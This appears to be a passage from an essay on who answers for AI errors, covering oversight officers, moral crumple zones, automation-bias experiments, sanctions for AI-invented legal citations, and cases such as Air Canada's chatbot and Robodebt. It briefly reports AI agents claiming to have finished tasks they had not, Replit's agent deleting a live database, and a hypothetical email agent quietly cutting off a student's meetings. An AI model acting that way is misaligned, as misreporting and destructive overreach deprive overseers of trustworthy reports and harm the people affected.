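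Reviewers can do more good by spotting patterns than by catching single errors. If three of the four errors concern people who travel to look after a parent, the officer can change how the system treats everyone in that position. Some harms show up only as patterns. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that handles a research leader's email. It declines one student's meeting requests, each time in favour of something more urgent, until she has lost her supervision. A reviewer who read each reply separately might approve them all.

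It would be unfair to blame the officer for missing one particular error among 40,000 decisions, but much fairer to blame her if the reviewer's notes showed the same mistake week after week and she never read them.

### Outputs that nobody can explain

An officer can look closely at a decision and still not know why the system made it. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, thinks people overstate this problem, because human decisions in war have always been opaque too. Fear, memory and haste affect them, and a soldier who fires by mistake may be unable to say why. An AI system can at least log the information it used and the options it rejected.

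Filler adds that a log doesn't make anybody accountable, though it gives investigators evidence for questioning people. That evidence may be weak. Baum and colleagues observe that a million machine-readable justifications are useless to an overseer who can't read them, and cite tests in which AI agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. The supplier may also hold some of the records the officer needs.

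Filler's remedy is to require the officer to know when the system is reliable, even if she can't explain each output. A commander who can't say when and why a system works has not earned the authority to delegate to it. Filler gives the example of a system that learned in cities to treat certain behaviour as hostile, though the same behaviour may be ordinary in the countryside. If an army moves the system there and it flags farmers as hostile, Filler blames whoever relied on its certificate without considering the change of setting.

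This is a reasonable demand of the benefits officer. She should know whether anyone tested the system on people who often cross a border, but she doesn't need to know how it weighs one record against another. If she can't find out whether it was tested, she may have to choose a simpler system. Filler thinks a predictable system can be ethically better than a more advanced one that nobody understands.

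But knowing where a system is generally reliable won't help with a fault that appears without warning, like the one in the colonel's gun. It also doesn't explain why the woman's payments stopped. Baum and colleagues hold that people keep their right to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its result. The office could have an official decide her case again from the beginning and explain the reasons for the new decision. That would justify or correct the result, although the cause of the original error might remain unknown.

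### The person nearest the failure

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was operating it, even if that person could do little about the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator can become a moral crumple zone, absorbing the blame and so protecting the reputation of the technology.

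One of her original cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. While trying to clear a blocked pipe, maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of water to part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

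Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but the plant's managers had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Somebody had also designed a control room that misled the operators.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. A pilot can recover from a stall only by lowering the nose. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air soon became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly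 lowered the nose, the warning began again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that definition, only the pilots had malfunctioned. Elish thinks they had enough information to save the plane, and she doesn't claim that they did nothing wrong. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers watching an autopilot fly, so they had little practice at taking over when it stopped.

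Some automated systems have no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several cancer patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer's software rather than the technicians. The public heard about these accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame straight after a well-publicised accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within about a week that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking had been off.

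Blame can also shift years after an accident. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight 447 and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court, which had acquitted both companies in 2023, had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. The appeal court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal. The father, who lost his son in the crash, wants the executives of the time to go to prison, but the case concerned only the companies.

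The ruling came 17 years after the crash and cleared the pilots of blame without assigning it to any other named person. Naming an AI officer in advance would avoid that outcome, but it could also deliberately create a moral crumple zone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in AI systems with a "human in the loop", where suppliers disclaim responsibility for the harm, and liability shifts to users and contractors.

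### No real power to stop the system

Giving the officer permission to switch the system off is unlikely to solve this problem, because her superiors would probably overrule her within hours. Without the system, her colleagues would have to make 40,000 decisions by hand that week, which would take 96 people even at five minutes per decision.

The officer would have more real power if she could stop only part of the system. For example, it could go on approving claims while the office suspended its recommendations to end people's payments. The office would overpay some claimants for a few weeks, but nobody would fall behind on the rent while engineers looked for the fault. So she would need permission to make those overpayments as well as to stop the system.

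Even that may come too late for a fast system, because AI agents can act before a human has time to intervene, as Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum*. They also argue that an AI agent can delete a live database only because people gave it the permissions. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data, the company separated development databases from live ones, which protects the data even if nobody is watching.

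The design of an officer's screen can also take away her power. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. 274 people recruited online watched videos of a delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one, depending on their group. On the last flight, the drone crashed whatever they did. The participants then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

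People who had only one option felt significantly less responsible than everyone else, and felt they had less to do with causing the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four or six options. The groups also did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the drone's developer, so people with one option did not shift responsibility to the developer.

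Participants with one option also made the best decisions on the first nine flights, because the simulated AI always left the right action available. Removing only two or four of the wrong actions did not measurably improve decisions. So in this task, letting the human choose did not improve safety, and without that choice there was little reason to have a human there.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Nobody's job or safety was at stake, and presumably few participants had much experience with drones. Still, participants felt about as responsible with two options as with six, which should worry anyone who designs an officer's job. An organisation could offer her one sensible option and one useless one, and she might still feel responsible for decisions she hardly controls. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices"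 and say they should not satisfy laws that require human oversight.

### Whom people blame when a machine shares the work

Other people may also overestimate an officer's control. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants were told about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more of it to the employee.

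In every study, participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the other team member was an AI system, by between 7 and 14 points. In the first study, 302 people imagined being the employee and gave themselves an average of 48 points when they worked with AI and 41 when they worked with a colleague. The gap was widest in the second study, where 602 people judged somebody else. When the team had falsified customers' finances, they gave the employee about 65 points alongside an AI system and 51 alongside a human. The results were nearly the same for a harmless-sounding filing error (65 and 54).

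Participants seem to have thought the employee was freer to choose than the AI system. In the second study, this perceived difference accounted for a little under half of the effect. Their views of the AI system's ability to plan, remember or tell right from wrong did not explain the effect.

The slider let participants divide responsibility only between the employee and the AI system, so they could not assign any to the bank or the company that supplied the AI. Given those options, they might have assigned less to the employee. The studies also covered only imaginary mistakes in bank lending. And it isn't obvious that participants were being unfair. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer, but anyone who thinks software cannot be responsible for anything should give the employee all 100 points, and would conclude that participants still gave the AI system a good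 deal of blame it could not deserve.

The stories did not mention how much time the employee had or whether she could overrule the AI system, and people apparently assumed she had some discretion. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if a story described the human as bound by procedure, but they have not tested this. Until someone does, an officer with little power has good reason to get her employer to publish, before anything goes wrong, what she can and cannot do.

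### Several officers, each with a part

Many organisations divide the work among several officers, and each can then reasonably say that another was responsible. Suppose one officer at the benefits office sets how confident the system must be before it recommends stopping a payment. She sets this threshold low because she believes the reviewers will catch the mistakes. The officer in charge of review hires only one reviewer because he believes his colleague chose the threshold carefully. Neither officer is obviously careless, but together their decisions leave 396 errors a week unchecked.

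Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who give a similar account of air strikes. The person who prepares the target file may feel that the commander pushed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander may believe the information in the file was good. When civilians die, everyone involved can conclude that somebody else was at fault. Bo also mentions "forced errors", mistakes that a person really does make but that earlier decisions in the system made inevitable. An official who approves a wrong recommendation after 20 seconds has made a forced error if her manager allowed her no more time.

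One remedy is to divide responsibility to match authority. Filler would hold developers responsible for design flaws they could have foreseen, operators for using the system sensibly in its setting, commanders for authorising its use, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. This would work for a fault that clearly belongs to one of them. But the benefits office's problem came from what two officers assumed about each other, so somebody must also be responsible for checking that their assumptions fit together. The head of the office is the natural choice, since she can give orders to both.

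Bo is sceptical of treating the commander's responsibility as a cure-all, although it would be simpler to hold the most senior person responsible for everything. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, would let the woman demand a full answer from both the office and the supplier, because one party's duty to answer doesn't reduce the other's. But in most public offices, several people share the job of overseeing AI agents or an institution is in charge, and Baum and colleagues say their account, which they developed for a single overseer, would need further work to cover those cases.

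### Moving responsibility upstream

Each of these limits is worst when the officer has to judge individual decisions as the system makes them. Several writers therefore propose holding people responsible for earlier choices, such as which system to use and what to let it do.

Michael Carey, who leads the American Society for AI, makes a military version of this proposal in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He argues that human approval of every attack requires a working radio link, enough time and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming often cuts the link to a drone before it strikes. When the link holds, operators may have only seconds to approve a target, and Carey calls such approval "laundering the machine’s judgment through a human signature".

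He would make commanders responsible for two choices that they have time to think about. The first is which program a drone runs, which determines what kinds of target it may attack and how independently it may act. The second is what limits to set on a map that divides the battlefield into cells. For each cell, the commander classifies the risk and limits how independently drones may act there for a fixed period. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably certified drone could attack by itself. In a cell with a hospital, a human would have to control the attack unless the drone had a higher rating. The drone carries the map, so the limits still apply if it loses radio contact. When the period ends, the drone switches to its most restrictive setting.

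This changes what the colonel has to answer for. She could not have known that the gun would mistake a slowing minibus for an ambush, but she could have found out that farm workers used the road every morning. If she let the gun fire without human approval at that hour, investigators could ask her why, and she would have had days to think about that decision. If she had restricted the gun properly and it fired anyway, they would question the people who certified it instead.

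Carey admits that getting the map right, and keeping it right as the battle moves, is "the real work". He expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps, as long as a human makes the final decision. But if the colonel had to approve 500 machine-drawn cells before breakfast, she would be in the same position as the reviewer with 20 seconds per case. Carey's answer is to reduce the number of decisions until a person can consider each one. That would require larger cells, which are more likely to contain both an enemy position and a school.

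Filler also thinks a commander exercises control mainly through testing, legal review and limits on what a system may do. He compares this to the US Navy's rule that a captain can lose her command over a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. The navy accepts that she has to sleep, but expects her to have built a crew that can act responsibly without her.

Baum and colleagues develop a civilian version. Before an AI agent starts work, the person in charge writes down its purposes, the limits of its authority, what it must weigh and when it must hand over to a human. Afterwards she examines what it did and revises these instructions. The benefits officer might rule that the system may never recommend stopping a payment on travel data alone, and that it must pause if its recommendations to stop payments rise by a fifth in a week. Baum and colleagues think the office should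 not yet use a high-risk system that it can't inspect or adjust in this way.

### Is blame fairer upstream, or only more remote?

The strongest reason for moving responsibility to the officer who sets the threshold is time. The pilots of Flight 447 had just over four minutes, while she may have weeks and can ask for advice. Her choice also affects far more people than any single approval. If she could have halved the errors by raising the threshold but decided against it to save money, she chose to let about 200 more people a week suffer a mistake. She may have had good reasons, but it is fair to ask her for them and to blame her if they are bad.

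However, she will never see those people's names. To her the woman is part of an error rate, and it is easier to accept a rate of 1% than to stop the payments of someone sitting across the desk. Filler shares this worry about military AI, which he describes as a possible "moral car wash" that lets leaders treat killing as authorised by a technical process and not as their own act. Moving responsibility to an earlier and more abstract decision could make this more tempting.

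Luck can also affect upstream responsibility, as it did with the two colonels who took the same gamble. If two benefits offices write the same instructions, only the one near a border may cut off claimants who cross it to care for relatives. Baum and colleagues would make its officer answer for the harm, but would blame her only if she could reasonably have been expected to think of those claimants.

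They also warn that written instructions and inspection schedules can create an illusion of control. An officer who signs a statement that the office will use AI "fairly and responsibly" has made no choice that could have prevented the woman's loss. If the officer's superiors blame her because her name is on the statement, they have only moved the moral crumple zone to a more senior post. But if she considered and rejected a ban on stopping payments based on travel data alone, her decision contributed directly to the loss. Upstream blame is therefore fair when it is for a specific choice she made that contributed to the harm.

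### What an officer should do if she lacks control

An officer who lacks authority, information, competence or time has at least a partial excuse for the system's mistakes, but a weaker one for not reporting what she lacks. The benefits officer can work out in a minute that her one reviewer sees about 1% of the decisions. She can write to the head of the office, explain that roughly 396 errors a week are getting through, and ask for four more reviewers to cover the travel cases or for permission to suspend the recommendations in those cases.

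If the head refuses, the blame for those errors should fall mainly on the head, who now has both the authority to act and the information. The officer can't make up for the refusal by agreeing to take the blame, because agreeing wouldn't give her any more control over the system. If she never wrote the letter, it would be fair to blame her for that, even though she could not have caught the error in the woman's case.

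## Does personal accountability make people check AI more carefully?

Part of the case for naming an officer to answer for an AI system is that someone who could lose her post over its mistakes will take more care. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing this idea on people who work with machines. They found that whether accountability makes people more careful depends heavily on what they have to answer for.

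### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the machine failed to point it out. She makes a commission error when she follows the machine without checking other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. The official who approved stopping the woman's payments made a commission error.

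In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew a simulated plane while watching a map and some gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

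These students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. So people can overestimate how many mistakes a machine makes and still not check it. The aid also improved the students' overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. The benefits office might likewise be right to keep its system, even though its officials miss some errors they would have noticed without it.

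### Answering for how you decided

In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it makes people think harder only under certain conditions. Before making a decision, an official must know that she will have to justify it. Her questioners should be reasonably well informed, want accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. She shouldn't know which answer they would prefer, and they should ask how she reached her decision, not just how it turned out.

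If one of these conditions is missing, accountability can do harm. An official who knows that her manager wants lower spending can please him by stopping more payments. If she learns only after making a decision that she must explain it, she will probably put her effort into defending it. A US National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts draws on the same research and warns that accountability "is no panacea".

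An official who must answer for her process can do something useful, such as checking another record or writing down why she disagrees with the system. If she answers only for the result, she has a reason to defend a decision once it starts to look bad. The reasonable-steps standard for senior bankers is a legal form of process accountability.

Process accountability also has limits. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. People who answered for their process did better than those who answered for results when the task was simple, but this advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, in which the clues have to be read together. Benefits cases often require reading clues together. For example, what a flight to Dublin means depends on whether the claimant has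 given up her flat or has a mother in hospital there.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who answered for both their process and their results were more accurate than those who answered only for their process. Process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also think that the research in favour of process accountability has blind spots. It therefore seems sensible to have an AI officer answer for results as well, provided they cover many decisions, because her system's error rate over a year is better evidence of her work than one unlucky case.

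### Students, pilots and second signatures

In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students again flew a simulated plane with a fallible aid, and the researchers told some of them that they would have to justify their performance, either overall or on a specific measure such as accuracy or speed. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors. An office that wants its officials to check more should therefore hold them to account for accuracy rather than the number of cases they clear.

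The same research group had less success with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in a modern cockpit and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported a similar pattern among both students and pilots, where those who felt accountable made fewer errors.

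That pattern doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Being conscientious may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check her instruments. If so, giving a careless pilot the same responsibility wouldn't make him careful. Pilots also answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little to their sense of accountability. A new title might likewise add little to an experienced official's.

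Having a second person sign off may not help much either. Skitka and her colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events the automated aid didn't announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

All these experiments used simple aids that people could check by glancing at a gauge. Checking whether a claimant has moved abroad takes much longer, so people may need a stronger reason to do it.

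### More at stake, but no more accurate

Recent experiments with AI have mostly raised the stakes by offering money. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by a chatbot were true, some with help from an AI fact-checker. They offered some participants a bonus that would double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right.

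The bonus made people slower but not significantly more accurate. On the 280 sentences the AI fact-checker was least confident about, people working without its help scored 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one. The bonus seemed to help unassisted people on the sentences the AI got wrong, which were harder. But it didn't stop people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict from relying too much on the AI.

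Changing what people saw on the screen worked better. When the fact-checker showed only its search results and quotations from its sources, without a verdict, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, and people did no worse on the sentences it got wrong. This benefit disappeared in a later round, when participants had more practice. By then, showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence in it, reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The fact-checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes, but people might then have even less reason to look for them.

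Higher stakes may even make people rely on AI more. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. The AI's advice was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group heard that the disease was mild and that their £1.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group heard that it was life-threatening and that their £4.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each case but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Johnson suggests that people who feel unsure under pressure may defer to the AI, possibly to share the responsibility.

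This experiment was small and its effect was modest. Neither Johnson nor Jain and colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions to anyone, so the studies tested something closer to accountability for results than for process.

A 2023 experiment came closer to what happens when an organisation names an officer. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes how 93 people assessed job applicants using a dashboard that gave each applicant a suitability score. Telling participants that the system made errors led them to verify its scores more thoroughly, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not.

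### Reviewing the wrong thing

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested how being reviewed affects people's use of AI. Each of the 220 participants identified 50 blurred images. After each first answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half knew in advance that the caller would also tell them how often they had switched compared with the average participant.

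This review had no effect on their pay, and the instructions didn't suggest that using AI was bad. Yet the people who expected the review switched 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They were also 55% more likely to say the call made them uncomfortable.

The participants were in a sense accountable for their process, but the review measured how often they followed the AI, not how well they judged its advice. If the benefits office ranked its officials by how often they overruled the system, they would probably overrule it more often, including when its recommendations were correct.

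It remains unclear which part of accountability matters most. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), registered in April 2026, describes a planned experiment that separates who bears the blame from whether anyone monitors the AI's performance and whether users can challenge its output.

These experiments also tested people who use AI directly, whereas an AI officer mostly affects checking by deciding how others work. Fear of losing her post might not make her better at spotting a wrong recommendation, but it might lead her to hire more reviewers or hide the AI's recommendation from them until they have read the evidence. That effect would be a better argument for naming an officer than the idea that worried people check more carefully, but it needs to be tested separately.

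### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Legal practice provides a test of this outside the laboratory. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on, and the judge can penalise her personally if she hasn't. AI systems sometimes invent court cases with plausible names and dates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which even specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. But a lawyer can usually find out in a few minutes whether a case exists.

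On 6 May 2026, a federal court in northern California penalized a lawyer for citing one fabricated case, in *Gregoire v. Board of Trustees of SF BART*. The ruling is listed in a public database of such cases kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. According to the database, the lawyer had to pay $1,000, take further legal training, and send the order to the client and to the bar, which regulates the profession. The database lists the use of AI as "implied", so the lawyer may not have admitted it.

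Many lawyers could earn $1,000 in a few hours, so sending the order to the client and the bar was probably the harsher part of the penalty. The client learned that the lawyer had put the case at risk, and so did the bar, which can discipline lawyers itself. In Bovens's terms, the lawyer then had to answer to two more forums.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists rulings going back to *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 New York case in which a lawyer relied on ChatGPT. The list had reached 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). It had grown to 1,545 by early June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

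### Do the sanctions work?

The total has tripled in less than ten months, but that doesn't show that sanctions fail, because lawyers' use of AI has been rising too. Suppose lawyers drafted 10,000 filings with AI last year, 100 of which contained an invented case, and 100,000 this year, 400 of which did. The number of bad filings would have quadrupled, but their share would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. Opposing lawyers and judges have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably catch more of them.

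Charlotin's list grew by about five cases a day both from late December to early June and from then until October. If AI use was rising throughout, a steady number of new cases could mean that lawyers had become more careful. It could also mean that the tools had improved, or that Charlotin could not find new rulings any faster.

The list also includes people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. An analysis by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society left them out to study lawyers. Its author warned that the sample was out of date almost immediately because new cases kept appearing.

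To find out whether sanctions work, researchers would need a random sample of filings, including those nobody complained about. They could check every citation with software and ask the lawyers whether they had used AI. They could then compare the share of AI-assisted filings that cite invented cases in courts that had toughened their penalties and in similar courts that hadn't. One American state changed its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, which would allow such a comparison. Researchers would also have to measure how often the tools invent cases, since a better tool could reduce bad filings even if lawyers checked less.

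The database shows that personal liability isn't enough to make every lawyer do a quick, simple check. An AI officer's checks are usually much harder.

### Playing safe

Fear of blame can also lead people to avoid useful tools. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Treasury Committee, whose inquiry led to the FCA's October guidance, appears to have received evidence that unclear requirements for managers and worries about individual liability may be slowing AI adoption in some parts of finance.

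The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who introduces a well-tested AI tool after hearing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the time customers wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the present rules. A cautious manager might therefore keep the old system, much as the FDA supervisor refused to sign an early approval for a safe drug.

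This evidence doesn't show how much useful AI the industry has given up. Most of the financial firms in the regulators' 2026 survey already used AI, so fear of liability hasn't kept them away from it altogether. Some caution is justified, since the committee heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of complex, opaque tools.

More liability doesn't necessarily mean more caution, either. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which moderate liability may lead doctors to use AI too little because they worry about being sued. When doctors' liability is high, AI companies have a stronger incentive to make their products accurate, and doctors may then use them too much. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that a penalty on the user also affects the supplier.

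Sometimes following the AI is the safest choice for the person deciding. Almog cites research suggesting that an algorithm's recommendation may protect a judge's reputation when a decision is visibly wrong. An official who wrongly overrules the system can't point to its recommendation in her defense, as she could if she had wrongly followed it. Irlenbusch's (2026) survey of economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI*, lists both defensive rejection and excessive conformity among the problems of accountability.

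Keeping records can add to this pressure. One of the ten doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting an AI's advice might affect their liability. The benefits office needs such records to find patterns in the system's errors. But if managers look at them only when an official has wrongly overruled the system, officials will learn to approve whatever it recommends.

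### Keeping quiet

People who fear blame may also hide their mistakes or their use of AI. Almog cites a 2025 study by Ling and Imas, which found that people under-report their use of AI because they think others disapprove of it. If an official doesn't admit that a chatbot wrote part of a report, her colleagues won't know to check it for typical chatbot errors, such as an invented football match.

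Doctors interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) saw a legal risk in reporting errors made by a tool that recommends drugs. They thought it would help if the tool displayed the relevant professional guidelines, because a doctor could then show that her report rested on accepted standards. The interviews did not measure how many errors go unreported because of this concern.

The benefits office could encourage such reports by promising not to punish officials who promptly report honest mistakes, while still punishing those who conceal them. American aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme can usually avoid a penalty. Under such a rule, the official who approved stopping the woman's payments could admit that she had never checked the address, and the office could look for other claimants cut off in the same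 way.

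## What must the organisation and the supplier answer for?

An official who promptly admits that she never checked the address helps the office find other victims, but she can't pay the woman's rent arrears, change the rule on travel data or open the supplier's logs. An AI officer can't do most of these things either. The benefits office controls the money and the rule, and its supplier holds much of the technical evidence.

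### A refund from Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot stated that customers who had already travelled could claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, as a page linked from its answer showed. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff later admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words".

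Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of the argument, though the Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* attributes it to the airline.

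Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care to keep that information accurate, and it had failed to take it. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools.

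Moffatt got the money without learning why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Rivers didn't need to know, because a screenshot showed what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The airline also produced no evidence of the true bereavement fare, so Rivers assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.

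The woman in the benefits office could win in a similar way, by proving that she never moved. A claimant who lost his payments because a system scored him as a likely fraudster would find it much harder, since he would need to know what went into the score.

### What Robodebt's victims received

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with much simpler technology, using rule-based automation rather than AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported when they claimed benefits. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job, the calculation gave her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. She received a demand for repayment unless she could disprove the calculation,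 often with payslips several years old.

In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in court that one such debt had no lawful basis. A Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet said none was needed.

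The commission also found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why his department's legal position had apparently changed. Morrison rejects this finding. The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

The consequences were modest. Morrison had already lost office in the 2022 election. Campbell resigned from a later government job soon after the report. In September 2024 the public service commissioner announced that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them. But the commissioner could fine or demote only those who still worked for the government. The national anti-corruption commission declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred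 to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. Two years after the report, nobody had been prosecuted.

The state paid the victims. The government agreed to refund about A$750 million that it had collected and to drop the remaining debts. In November 2020 it settled a class action for A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. Shared among hundreds of thousands of people, that was a few hundred dollars each at most. The victims' lawyers later challenged the settlement, using the Royal Commission's evidence about what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

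So the explanation was worth more than four times the original compensation. No single officer could have supplied it, because it depended on documents from several departments and on testimony from people who had reasons not to volunteer it. The commission also led the government to review the law on automated decisions. According to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* (2025), the review covered safeguards before a system starts, while it runs and after each decision.

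### A cabinet resigns

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. A family could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model that helped select claims for staff to check and treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But people had made the repayment rules that ruined those families.

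A parliamentary inquiry described the affair in December 2020 as an "unprecedented injustice". On 15 January 2021 Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned.

By resigning, the government accepted the failure as its own instead of leaving it with a few tax inspectors. But most of the ministers lost very little. An election was already due in March, and they stayed on as caretakers until a new cabinet took over. Rutte's party won the most seats, and in January 2022 he became prime minister again. A joint resignation also imposes the same penalty on ministers who ignored a warning and those who never received one. Eric Wiebes, who had earlier been the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, left at once, and the public learned more about his own part from that than from the joint resignation.

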